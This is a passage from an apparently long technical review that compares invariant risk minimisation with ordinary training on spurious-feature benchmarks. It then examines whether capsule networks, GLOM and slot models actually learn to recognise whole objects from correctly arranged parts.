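In the test environment, this predictor has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the full version of IRM. Adding environments where colour is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change the solution. However, all three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions, since shape outweighs colour in each, so the failure affects confidence but not accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

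In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya argue that IRM compares environments only indirectly. The full version requires the average label to match the network's output in each environment separately, and the environments agree with one another only as a result. IRMv1 weakens each of these requirements, so the agreement is lost. Their alternative compares the environments directly, by requiring the network's average output for each label, Eₑ[Φ(*X*) | *Y*], to be the same in every environment. For linear problems, they proved that a practical version of this removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. It also did much better than IRMv1 on their image tests.

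The repair assumes that the core features have the same distribution for each label in every environment. If cats hide behind furniture more often in one town, even an excellent network may give them lower average scores there, and the method would treat this as a fault. Such changes cause problems for IRM too. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), when the distribution of the core features shifted, the IRM penalty was less sensitive than a newer penalty to classifiers that used spurious features.

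### Two unstable cues can make a stable one

With too few environments, a classifier can meet even IRM's full constraint while relying on spurious features. Suppose cows and camels appear in two countries, and two background features each vary around an average. For cows, greenness averages 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, while the amount of cloud averages 2 in the first and 1 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so a classifier can meet the constraint by using the sum and ignoring the animal. If a third country were added where both features averaged 1 for cows, the sum there would average 2, and the classifier would no longer meet the constraint.

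*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that this problem is general for linear data of this kind. The best solution to IRM's objective uses only the core features if and only if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, adding some combination of spurious features always lowers the training loss without violating the constraint. A predictor that uses *only* spurious features can even satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best predictor that uses only core features. Photographs presumably contain far more background features than there are training environments.

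*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include three of IRM's inventors, confirms the dependence on the number of environments using small artificial problems. In one problem, five spurious features separate the classes more widely than the core features do. IRMv1 did no better than ERM with three environments, and came close to the best possible result only with about six, one more than the number of spurious features.

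Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear network that uses only the core features on pictures resembling those from a training environment, and behaves like a network trained with ERM on all others. Hardly any training pictures are of the second kind, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all pictures are of the second kind, and the network can get nearly all of them wrong if the spurious correlation is reversed there. Adding training environments until they cover the whole range of conditions could prevent this, but then ERM should do well too. The proof establishes that such a network exists, but doesn't show that training would find it.

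Training does seem to find something similar in at least one case. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, made a version of Colored MNIST in which one class makes up 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 10% in the other. The environment alone is therefore enough to predict a picture's label correctly 90% of the time, and the colours help to identify the environment. A network can give pictures from the two environments different feature values, and if no value occurs in both, IRM's constraint has nothing to compare.

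In these experiments, IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once colour predicted the label more reliably than shape, which was 75% reliable. Guo and colleagues think this problem doesn't show up in the original Colored MNIST because its two training environments are too similar for a network to distinguish. They improved accuracy considerably by adding a second penalty, which pushes the features of pictures with the same label to have the same distribution in every environment.

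### A harder comparison with ERM

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST largely disappeared in a fairer and much larger comparison by two of its inventors. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They gave every method the same network designs, image augmentation and number of attempts to find good settings.

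| Collection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap animals | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Average of all seven | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, however the settings were chosen. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, without which its average would nearly match ERM's. The Colored MNIST figures are averages over using each of the three environments as the test set, so they aren't directly comparable with the original 66.9%.

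The last row shows that IRM can still help with coloured digits if someone knows which settings to use. Researchers normally set aside some pictures from the training environments and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on them. In Colored MNIST this favours networks that use colour, because a network that ignores colour is less accurate in the training environments. Choosing the settings using pictures from the test environment avoids the problem, but in practice nobody has labelled pictures from the environment where the network will fail. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

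Most of these collections may give IRM little to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one in which the environment changes the true relation between picture and label. In the others, the environment changes what the pictures look like, but a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". If the relation hardly varies, a method that searches for stable relations has no obvious advantage. But IRM gained less than a point on the camera-trap pictures, which come from the same source as the ones on which Beery and colleagues found large errors at new locations.

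### Stable but hard to find

Even when the data identify a stable feature, there may be no fast method for finding it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems in which the only stable and useful feature is a combination of a few inputs hidden among many. Trying every combination would find it from a moderate number of examples, but the search can take too long. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 inputs from 20 and about 660 billion ways to choose 4 from 2,000, and the number grows exponentially as the hidden combination gets longer.

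Zhou and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can reliably solve all of these problems with a comparable number of examples, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. The difficulty remains with only two environments, and improving the penalty wouldn't remove it because it lies in the search itself. In smaller artificial problems, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search.

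This result is about the worst case and rests on an unproven assumption. The paper also lists conditions that make the search easy. One is that each spurious feature's link to the label clearly varies between environments while the core features stay stable. Datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition. It's unclear whether the arrangement of an object's parts is more like these easy cases or the hard ones.

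The more practical finding is that the differences between environments matter more than their number. In a linear model with *d* inputs, *k* core features and *E* environments, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²),

where γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. If the environments don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

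On Waterbirds, with a strong link between bird and background, IRM reached 74% accuracy on the worst group and ERM reached 68%. With the link removed, IRM reached 86% and ERM reached 84%. Zhou and colleagues present the second setting as having more diverse environments, but removing the link also makes the task easier for any method. Accuracy rose by 12 points for IRM and 16 for ERM, while the two methods differed by at most 6 points in either setting.

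### Adding a party to the two towns

None of these experiments tested loose or rearranged parts, so what follows is reasoning from IRM's definition and not an experimental result.

Ears are equally reliable in both towns, so a rule that answers "cat" whenever it detects ears satisfies the constraint exactly. A rule that recognises the whole cat also satisfies it. IRM then selects whichever rule has the lower training loss. The ear rule gets 2% of the pictures wrong, but checking one more part, such as the muzzle, is enough to correct those errors. ERM penalises the same errors, so for ears the constraint adds nothing to ordinary training.

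The same applies to scattered parts. If every bicycle in every environment is in one piece, counting wheels and saddles is as stable as checking for a connected frame. Yang and colleagues made the general point with cats and foxes, as section 6 described. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) gives an example closer to parts and wholes, using graphs, which are sets of linked points. One small substructure occurs in every graph labelled "house" but also in one labelled "grid", so it is invariant but not enough to identify a house.

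Suppose we add section 6's fancy-dress party as a third training environment. Ears are visible there on 490 of the 500 cats and 490 of the 500 people. To calculate the penalty, we set the label to +1 for a cat and −1 otherwise, and use half the squared error as the loss. The best ear rule for the towns outputs 0.96 when it detects ears and −0.96 when it doesn't. Its gradient in each environment is the average of (output − label) × output.

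| Environment | Probability of a cat, given ears | Probability of a cat, given no ears | Gradient for the ear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Town B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Party | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At the party, the ear rule would do best with a multiplier of 0, which means ignoring the ears. The penalty is λ × 0.92², or about 0.85λ, so a large λ penalises the rule heavily. A rule that accepts cats and rejects people in headbands has no errors in any of the three environments and no penalty. IRM can therefore reject a part-only rule, but only if the training data include pictures of the part without the object.

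IRM might also overcorrect. Suppose some cats in the towns are hidden behind sofas with only their ears showing, and some guests at the party are hidden in the same way. If the visible pixels look alike, they make a cat highly probable in the towns but less probable at the party. A stable rule can't treat such a picture as strong evidence for a cat, even in the towns, where that would usually be right. To meet the constraint, the network would have to discard useful evidence. It would have fewer false alarms from loose ears, but it would miss more partly hidden cats, a problem discussed in section 1.

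### Would ERM learn the same from the party?

ERM would also push the network strongly away from the ear rule. Across all 3,000 pictures, that rule makes 540 errors (18%), 490 of them on costume ears at the party, while a rule that separates cats from costumes makes none. ERM can favour the second rule without comparing environments because the pooled pictures already contain the counterexamples.

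Arjovsky and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, one of two imaginary students argues that most image classification means predicting the labels people assign after looking at the pictures. If people agree with each other and label in the same way everywhere, the pixels almost completely determine the label, by the same rule in every environment. ERM then has a good chance of learning that rule. When some network can predict every label correctly, reducing the training error to zero also brings the trained network closer to a stable rule, although this may take data from many environments.

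By that argument, Colored MNIST is unusual because of its flipped labels. Shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, so ERM gains from using colour however well it recognises digits. In ordinary photographs, a person can see that a headband isn't a cat, so the shape of the whole animal has no built-in error rate that a spurious feature could improve on. The students name exceptions, including too little data, environments whose pictures barely overlap, and labels that don't come from the picture, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

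However, training may not find a perfect rule even when one exists. One of the small problems in the paper by Aubin and colleagues imitates the cows and camels example, with labels that depend entirely on the animal features. The values of these features are a hundred times smaller than those of the background features, so a network needs very large weights to use them. With the background features shuffled among the test examples, ERM mislabelled 40–47% of them and IRMv1 mislabelled 42–50%, although a rule with no errors exists. Neither method overcame the preference for easy features described in section 5.

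The result also shows that the penalty is weak when labels are predictable. If a network's output equals the label for every training picture, (output − label) × output is zero for each picture, so the penalty is zero in every environment, whatever features the network used. Guo and colleagues use this calculation to show that a perfect predictor satisfies IRMv1, but it also applies to a network that uses the ear rule and memorises the 490 people in costume. The experiments with Waterbirds suggest that large networks often memorise exceptions.

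Memorising is easier when loose ears are rare. If each town supplied 50,000 pictures and the party still supplied 1,000, costume ears would make up less than 0.5% of the pooled data. IRM averages the loss within each environment before adding the losses together, so the party would still get a third of the weight. This could help, but the benefit comes from the weighting, which ERM can also use, rather than from the invariance penalty.

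Both methods could also learn the wrong exception. If loose ears appear only at parties, a network may learn to use the whole animal when it sees balloons and rely on ears everywhere else. The towns contain no costume ears, so this works in all three environments, apart from the few errors the ear rule makes in the towns. But it fails on a child wearing cat ears in a classroom. This network is similar to the two-way network that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. IRM's constraint doesn't rule it out if the network's outputs at the party never coincide with its outputs in the towns.

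A better training set would show loose ears in many settings, including both towns, and make them more common in some environments than in others. The ear rule would then be unstable in every setting, so the network couldn't use the setting to tell when ears are reliable. The same pictures would also help ERM. IRM would be most likely to improve on ERM if loose ears were still rare enough for ERM to tolerate the errors, but their frequency varied enough between environments for the penalty to detect them. The network would also need not to have memorised the exceptions already.

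## Do capsule networks detect wholes from agreeing parts?

Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation do little to make a network reject loose cat ears unless some training pictures contain them. A network might not need such pictures if its design required an object's parts to fit together. Capsule networks are an attempt at such a design. They replace single units with capsules, which are groups of units that together represent whether a part or object is present and its pose (its position, size and orientation relative to the viewer).

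### Predicting the face from the mouth

A capsule network is designed to report a face only when the parts it detects predict the same position for that face. Suppose a face's eyes lie 20 pixels above its centre and its mouth 30 pixels below. If the network finds eyes at a height of 120 pixels and a mouth at 70, both imply a face centred at 100. If someone swaps them, the mouth at 120 implies a centre at 150 and the eyes at 70 imply a centre at 50. No single face fits both predictions, so the network should not report one, even though all the parts are present.

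Representing poses as matrices extends this to size and orientation. *Are capsules a good idea?* (Smith, 2020) explains that if the whole object has pose *A*, and *M* is a part's pose relative to the object, then the part's pose in the picture is *AM*. So a part with pose *P* predicts that the object has pose *PM*⁻¹. Tilting the face changes *A* and *P* but not *M*, so a network that learned *M* from upright faces could also recognise tilted ones.

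In *Learning with Capsules*, a survey of the field, De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call the failure to reject a jumbled face the "Picasso problem" and write that capsule networks solve it "in the ideal case". One reason for optimism is that parts rarely agree by chance. Two random directions in a plane lie within 10 degrees of each other about one time in 18, and in a 16-dimensional space this happens far less often.

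### Routing by agreement, step by step

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) turned the idea into CapsNet, a network for handwritten digits. Two convolutional layers turn a picture into 1,152 primary capsules, which stand for parts. Above them are ten digit capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector, which has 8 numbers for a primary capsule and 16 for a digit capsule. The vector's length represents the probability that the part or digit is present, and its direction represents the pose and other properties, such as stroke thickness.

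The two layers of capsules interact as follows:

1. Each primary capsule *i* makes a prediction, or vote, for each digit capsule *j*. It multiplies its output *u*ᵢ by a learned matrix: *û*ᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ.
2. Coupling weights *c*ᵢⱼ determine how much each vote counts. They are the softmax of running scores *b*ᵢⱼ, so the weights of one primary capsule add up to 1. All the scores start at 0, which gives each of the ten digits a weight of 0.1.
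3. Each digit capsule adds up its weighted votes: *s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*û*ᵢⱼ.
4. The squashing function reduces the length of this sum to less than 1 and keeps its direction: *v*ⱼ = (|*s*ⱼ|² / (1 + |*s*ⱼ|²)) × *s*ⱼ/|*s*ⱼ|.
5. The network adds the scalar product of *û*ᵢⱼ and *v*ⱼ to *b*ᵢⱼ and returns to step 2. This product is large when the vote points in the same direction as the digit capsule's output, so votes that match the consensus gain weight.

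Sabour and colleagues usually ran three rounds. Training sets the matrices, but the network works out the coupling weights afresh for each picture.

For training, they used a separate margin loss for each digit *k*:

*L*ₖ = *T*ₖ max(0, 0.9 − |*v*ₖ|)² + 0.5(1 − *T*ₖ) max(0, |*v*ₖ| − 0.1)²,

where *T*ₖ is 1 if the digit is present and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero if the capsule's length is at least 0.9 when its digit is present and at most 0.1 when it is absent. A length of 0.69 costs about 0.04 in a picture with the digit and 0.17 in one without it. Unlike softmax probabilities, the ten lengths don't have to add up to 1, so CapsNet could answer "none of these" by making all of them short. But every training picture contains a digit, so training never rewards that answer.

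A smaller example shows how agreement affects the output. It has three parts and two possible wholes, a face and a house, so every coupling weight starts at 0.5. Each vote has length 1. If the three votes for "face" point in the same direction, their weighted sum has length 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the squashing function reduces to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. If the votes point 120 degrees apart, they cancel out and the output is 0.

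Further rounds shift more weight to the whole whose votes agree. If the votes for "face" are aligned and those for "house" cancel out, each part's score for "face" rises by 0.69 and its score for "house" stays at 0. The softmax then gives "face" a weight of 0.67, and the output for "face" rises to 0.80. In the third round, the weight is 0.82 and the output is 0.86.

The votes of jumbled parts would not usually cancel so neatly. If three unit votes point in random directions, the squared length of their sum averages 3. With weights of 0.5, the sum is typically about 0.87 long and the output about 0.43. The contrast between aligned and random votes grows with the number of votes. With 100 votes, the aligned sum is about ten times as long as the random one.

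### One long vote

The output's length depends only on the length of the weighted sum, so one long vote can have the same effect as several votes that agree. The table shows the first round of routing, with coupling weights of 0.5.

| Votes for "face" | Length of weighted sum | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Three of length 1, aligned | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Three of length 1, 120 degrees apart | 0 | 0 |
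| Two of length 1, aligned | 1 | 0.50 |
| One of length 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| One of length 6 | 3 | 0.90 |

When votes have unit length, a single part produces only a weak response. But a single vote of length 6 produces a stronger response than three aligned unit votes. Even if two unit votes pointed in the opposite direction, the output would still be 0.80. A primary capsule's own output is always shorter than 1, but its matrix can lengthen the vote without limit. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prevent the capsule from responding to a single part.

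Training even favours longer votes, because three aligned unit votes produce an output of only 0.86 after three rounds, which leaves a small loss when a face is present. A single vote of length 6 reduces that loss to zero. A missing part adds no vote, so it lowers the output only by making the sum shorter, and longer votes from other parts can make up for that. BagNet had a similar weakness with the missing bicycle frame.

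The votes might also agree when the parts are in the wrong places. A matrix can turn almost any output of the mouth capsule into a vote in one fixed direction, regardless of where the mouth is. If the matrices for the eyes and nose used the same direction, a jumbled face would produce as much agreement as an intact one, and the face capsule would respond only to how many parts were present. CapsNet's training partly protects against this, because a decoder redraws the picture from the correct digit capsule alone, so that capsule has to carry information about the pose. However, Sabour and colleagues multiplied this reconstruction loss by 0.0005 to keep it from dominating, and no training picture shows a jumbled digit.

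The primary capsules in this network can also cover much of a digit rather than just a small part. After two layers of 9 × 9 filters, each one takes input from a square 17 pixels wide, while a standard digit fits into a box 20 pixels wide. One primary capsule can therefore cover up to 72% of that box, which is probably enough to recognise many digits without the others.

All of this follows from the equations, and it shows what CapsNet could learn, not what it does learn.

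### Overlapping and tilted digits

On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, CapsNet had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a CNN with about four times as many parameters. Routing helped mainly when combined with the decoder. Without the decoder, the error was 0.34% with one round of routing and 0.35% with three.

Sabour and colleagues also overlaid pairs of different digits, with bounding boxes that overlapped by 80% on average. CapsNet's error was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the CNN, and rose to 7.5% with only one round of routing. The task suits routing because the network has to determine which strokes belong to which digit.

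The third test used AffNIST, a set of digits that have been slightly rotated, stretched, slanted and shifted. The researchers trained both networks on digits that were only shifted, and stopped when each reached about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits. CapsNet then scored 79% on AffNIST, and the CNN scored 66%.

None of these tasks requires a network to reject an object whose parts are in the wrong places. A tilted 7 has the same arrangement of strokes as an upright one, and each picture of overlapping digits contains two complete digits.

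### Clusters of votes, and objects that predict parts

A 2018 follow-up, EM routing, treats the votes as points and looks for clusters among them. Smith explains it as a form of mixture model in which each whole is the centre of a cluster. The algorithm alternates between assigning parts to wholes and updating the wholes' poses. A tight cluster indicates that the object is present. Clustering measures agreement more directly than adding vectors does, so a long vote has no automatic advantage. But a single vote always forms a perfectly tight cluster, so the result still depends on how much support a cluster needs.

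*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the direction of prediction, so that objects predict their parts. The network is trained without labels. One stage learns small image templates, usually strokes, and redraws the picture by moving, rotating and stretching them. Another stage groups these parts into objects and predicts each part's pose from its object.

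The researchers then grouped pictures by their active object capsules and matched the groups to classes. This gave the right class for 98.5% of MNIST digits, 55% of photographed house numbers and 25% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They suggest that fixed templates are too simple for real photographs.

The geometry helped most in a toy problem. The network received up to 11 points from two squares and a triangle of varying size, position and orientation, and had to group the points that belonged together. The best version made errors on 2.8% of the points, compared with 26% at best for a network with the same encoder but no built-in geometry.

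For these points, the training also included a penalty that encouraged every active object to explain at least two parts. This is the most direct protection against a part-only response in any of these designs, but Kosiorek and colleagues didn't use it for images. Their objective for images multiplies one factor per part, each raised to the power *d*, the probability that the part is present. For a missing part *d* is 0, so its factor is 1 and its absence doesn't directly lower the product. An object capsule is penalized indirectly for predicting parts that aren't there, but it can avoid this by predicting them less strongly for that picture. A lone stroke could therefore count as a digit whose other strokes are missing.

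The network also allows only one copy of each part per picture, so it would have to learn separate templates for a bicycle's front and rear wheels, even though they look alike.

### A simpler CNN does better

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, asked which features of CapsNet were responsible for its results. The CNN in the original comparison had no global average pooling (averaging over all positions, as described in section 2), so they built a CNN with CapsNet's two convolutional layers, average pooling and a linear classifier. They again stopped training at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

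| Network | Accuracy on AffNIST |
|---|---|
| Original CNN baseline | 66% |
| CapsNet | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 81.81% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices | 89.03% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices, without routing | 93.21% |
| Simple CNN with average pooling | 94.11% |

The simple CNN had 5.3 million parameters and CapsNet 13.5 million. Removing routing improved both versions of CapsNet. In a separate experiment without early stopping, adding routing lowered accuracy from 93.55% to 90.07%. Sharing the matrices, so that primary capsules at different positions vote in the same way, made the biggest difference, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a hidden form of average pooling. CapsNet also scored higher with larger filters, reaching 87% with 11 × 11 filters compared with 61% with 3 × 3.

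They also found that CapsNet's advantage on overlapping digits came mainly from the extra capacity of its matrices. But some components did help. For instance, removing the squashing function lowered accuracy on AffNIST from 93.55% to 80.42%.

These results undermine the claim that routing makes a network robust to changes of viewpoint, but they are much weaker evidence about how it handles jumbled parts. The CNN with the best AffNIST score averages features from 17-pixel squares and applies a linear classifier, so it is a bag-of-features model like BagNet, though its patches cover most of a digit. Since such a model can get the best score, AffNIST doesn't measure sensitivity to how distant parts fit together.

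### Capsules that are always on, or always off

A stack of capsule layers should produce a tree for each picture, with strokes or edges at the bottom, larger parts above them and objects at the top. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) looked for such trees in 121 versions of CapsNet and found none.

If the tree depends on the picture, a capsule should send its output to different capsules for different pictures. The researchers calculated how many destinations each capsule effectively used. In a network with 16 capsules in each layer below the output, capsules in the second and third layers effectively used fewer than two of the 16 above them, so their routes were almost fixed. Routing varied more just below the output, where the labels affect training directly. Routing varied even less in networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10.

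The primary capsules were active for every picture, so they couldn't indicate a missing part by being inactive. Rotating, scaling or shifting a digit also changed the lengths of the capsules' outputs, although only their directions should have changed.

Higher up, the opposite problem appeared. In the layer below the output, 63% of the capsules were dead, meaning that they had almost no output for any picture. In other versions the figure reached 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to the gradients used in training. For a capsule *u* below the top layer and one of its matrices *W*, they are

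∂*L*/∂*W* = (∂*L*/∂*û*) · *u* and ∂*L*/∂*u* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*û*) · *W*.

The change in the matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrix. Once both are close to zero, neither can recover. The margin loss keeps the top capsules active because it acts on them directly, but it doesn't act directly on the layers in between. Adding layers therefore produces more dead capsules instead of a richer hierarchy. Networks with fixed, equal coupling weights were more accurate because they used all their capsules.

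In capsule routing, the softmax makes each lower capsule divide a total weight of 1 among the capsules above, so a higher capsule can receive almost no weight. Transformers avoid this problem by applying the softmax across the inputs to each output, so every output receives a total weight of 1.

Routing also requires many weights, because every pair of capsules has its own matrix. Two layers of *n* capsules each, with *d* numbers per capsule, need *n*²*d*² weights, or 256 million for 1,000 capsules with 16 numbers. The number of weights in attention grows only with *d*². The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite for ImageNet reached 60.07% top-1 accuracy, while the best transformers and CNNs exceeded 90%.

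### Finding the parts

A network can fail to build a hierarchy because it can't find the parts, or because it can't combine them. To separate these problems, *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) introduces artificial pictures in which lines form characters and characters form words. The program that draws each picture also records the class and pose of every part.

A small modern CNN needed far fewer examples than CapsNet to learn to classify single objects from pixels. Both networks improved when the pixels were replaced with features from another CNN, which had been trained to predict the poses of the parts. CapsNet improved much more, and the two networks then performed about equally well. CapsNet's main difficulty had been finding the parts. Even with that help, it was no better than a CNN at inferring wholes from parts, which it was designed to do well.

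Another test gave networks the exact poses of the parts of one to three objects, in random order, and required them to output the objects. The Set Transformer, a network based on self-attention, had less than a tenth of the alternatives' error when it used at least two layers. One layer wasn't enough, even with about four times as many parameters. The alternatives were simpler networks that didn't include CapsNet, so the test doesn't compare self-attention with routing.

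Kosiorek and colleagues had already found that their own capsules relied heavily on attention. Replacing their Set Transformer with a simple network lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 73.0% on MNIST and from 92.2% to 52.5% on AffNIST. This reliance on attention may help explain why some transformers without capsules do well on the visual anagrams in section 3. But the parts in Levi and van der Wilk's test always came from complete characters, so the test never required the network to reject parts that formed no object.

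Smith's own capsule model ran into the problem of finding parts. AffNIST rotates digits by at most about 20 degrees, so he tried larger rotations. After training on upright digits, the model's accuracy was 97% on upright digits but 65% on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The encoder, which infers the poses from the pixels, may have failed because it wasn't trained on rotated digits, so he added some to the training set. Accuracy still fell considerably as the range of rotations grew, and the stacked capsule autoencoder showed a similar effect.

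The model's reconstructed images suggested that it used different templates for the same stroke when digits were at very different angles. The images looked right, but the model no longer represented a rotated digit as the same parts in new poses, so the object capsules had no stable arrangement of parts to learn. The object capsules can start learning only after the part capsules have begun to reconstruct the images, which is too late to correct this.

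Symmetry could make this problem worse. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its orientation is ambiguous, but the model still has to assign it one. Similarly, you can't tell from a plain wheel how far a bicycle is tilted, so the wheel's vote on the bicycle's pose would be partly arbitrary.

Smith also questions whether objects have a fixed set of parts. The Chinese character 明, "bright", contains the characters for sun and moon. A beginner might treat those two as its parts, a calligrapher might choose the strokes, and a fluent reader might not divide it at all. Pictures of characters, however many, are not enough to determine which division is correct.

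### Are these faults of one design?

Defenders of capsules can reply that most of these tests concern the original 2017 CapsNet. Mitterreiter and colleagues say they studied that network because researchers disagree about what counts as a capsule network and no single study could cover every design. They expect other designs with softmax routing to have similar problems, but they didn't test this.

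The figures from Gu and colleagues partly support the defence. They list earlier AffNIST results of 93.1% for EM routing and 92.21% for the stacked capsule autoencoder. Both are slightly below the simple CNN's 94.11%, but close enough to show that the original 79% is a poor guide to later versions.

Some later designs try to correct routing itself. *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) points out that ordinary routing doesn't require a clear tree, in which each part gives all its weight to one object. In the example with the face and the house, each part still gave 18% of its weight to the house after three rounds. The paper proposes a method that pushes the weights toward a clear tree, but the tree can still be wrong, since a loose eye could also give all its weight to "face". *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) describes capsules that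 represent presence by a number separate from the feature vector. This removes the direct link between a long vector and a confident answer, but it doesn't determine how many parts an object needs.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also blame hardware and software, because common chips and programming tools are optimised for the operations in standard networks. In one comparison they cite, a capsule network needed about a quarter of a CNN's arithmetic operations and a sixteenth of its parameters, yet it ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. They conclude that nobody has properly tested capsules at scale, and that better primary capsules might also improve routing.

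Capsule networks have done well on some specialised tasks with little data. A version for medical scans achieved the best result at the time on a set of lung images, with 95.4% fewer parameters than the network it was based on. This supports the claim that capsule networks are efficient, but it doesn't show that the capsules had learned parts and wholes. In 2025 Levi and van der Wilk still knew of no evidence that capsule networks learn to infer part-whole hierarchies efficiently.

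### From votes to islands

Geoffrey Hinton, one of CapsNet's inventors, later proposed GLOM, a design without routing, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021). Every location in the picture has several vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. At a location on the nose, one vector might represent the nose and another the face. Locations on the nose should converge on the same nose vector, and locations on the face should converge on the same face vector. Hinton calls a region of matching vectors an island of agreement. An island can have any shape, so the network doesn't need to reserve a capsule for each possible part.

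GLOM was a proposal, and later researchers tried to build it. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022) shows islands on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small islands for parts at the lower levels and larger ones above. The upper-level islands are similar to each other because training the network to classify pictures pushes all locations to agree on one whole. This could be a problem for jumbled pictures, because if training rewards every location for agreeing on "face", agreement no longer shows that the parts fit together.

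Modi and Rawat (2026) present a more elaborate successor in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*. They object that in a capsule network, all the parts of a face send votes to a single face capsule, which requires too many decisions about where each vote should go. In their network, each part predicts its own copy of the face vector, and parts belong together if their copies match. Networks running up and down between levels adjust the vectors over several rounds. The angle between a part's vector and its whole's vector is meant to settle at a fixed value, which they call a canonical lock.

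Modi and Rawat demonstrate these locks with one whole vector and three part vectors. The parts became perpendicular to the whole after about 30 rounds from one starting arrangement, and after about 60 when all four vectors started identical. They acknowledge the objection that random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. They answer that a network could learn any angle, but they expect an angle such as 60 degrees to take many more rounds. So the demonstration is weak evidence that the angles encode anything about parts and wholes.

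Their main image example divides a face into five levels. The lowest has 11 classes, including each eye, each eyebrow and the nose. Higher levels merge these until only "face" and "background" remain. For the one face whose figures they report, accuracy was 91.9% at the lowest level, then 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2% at successively higher levels.

Accuracy drops from 91.9% to 90.0% even though a pixel that belongs to the left eyebrow always belongs to "eyebrows" at the next level. A network that combined its own predictions consistently could not lose accuracy there. If the figures are shares of pixels, at least 1.9% of the pixels had the right part but the wrong whole. Accuracy increases further up, but this is less impressive because there are fewer classes to confuse. Modi and Rawat also say that the network generalises with "competitive accuracies" after training on a single example,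 but they leave the figures to a later paper.

The face example doesn't test whether the network uses the arrangement of parts, either. A fixed table determines the higher-level labels, so every pixel labelled "mouth" is also labelled "face". A network that recognised a mouth from local detail could label it correctly at all five levels, and would presumably give it the same labels if it were on the forehead.

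Related work uses slots, which are vectors that compete to represent different regions of a picture. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) extends them to two levels, objects and parts, and one version assigns part slots to object slots much as routing assigns parts to wholes. The study compares object slots, part slots and both together as input to a language model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. This comparison measures whether a hierarchy is useful for describing pictures, but not whether it rejects an impossible object.

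### The untested jumbled face

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a jumbled face to illustrate the case for capsules, but they cite no experiment that tests a capsule network on one. The other studies described here don't report a test with jumbled faces or isolated parts either, and none was found elsewhere, although one may exist. The claim that capsules solve the Picasso problem is therefore based on how the designs should work, and the evidence that CapsNet forms no hierarchy makes the claim doubtful, at least for that network.

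A capsule network that rejects jumbled faces might still accept a loose part. The parts of a jumbled face can cast conflicting votes, but a lone eye casts only one vote, so no conflict can arise. To reject the eye, the network would also need to limit the length of a single vote or require support from several parts, as Kosiorek and colleagues did for their squares and triangles.

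## Which other changes to training or architecture make networks use the whole object?

Besides capsule networks, researchers have tried changing the training pictures, removing the background and processing the parts separately. Most of these methods are meant to reduce reliance on the object's surroundings, which generative classifiers also reduce (section 5). Fewer address the arrangement of the parts. Pre-training with captions or without labels has produced the best scores on the anagram test of arrangement (section 3).

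### Same letters, different places

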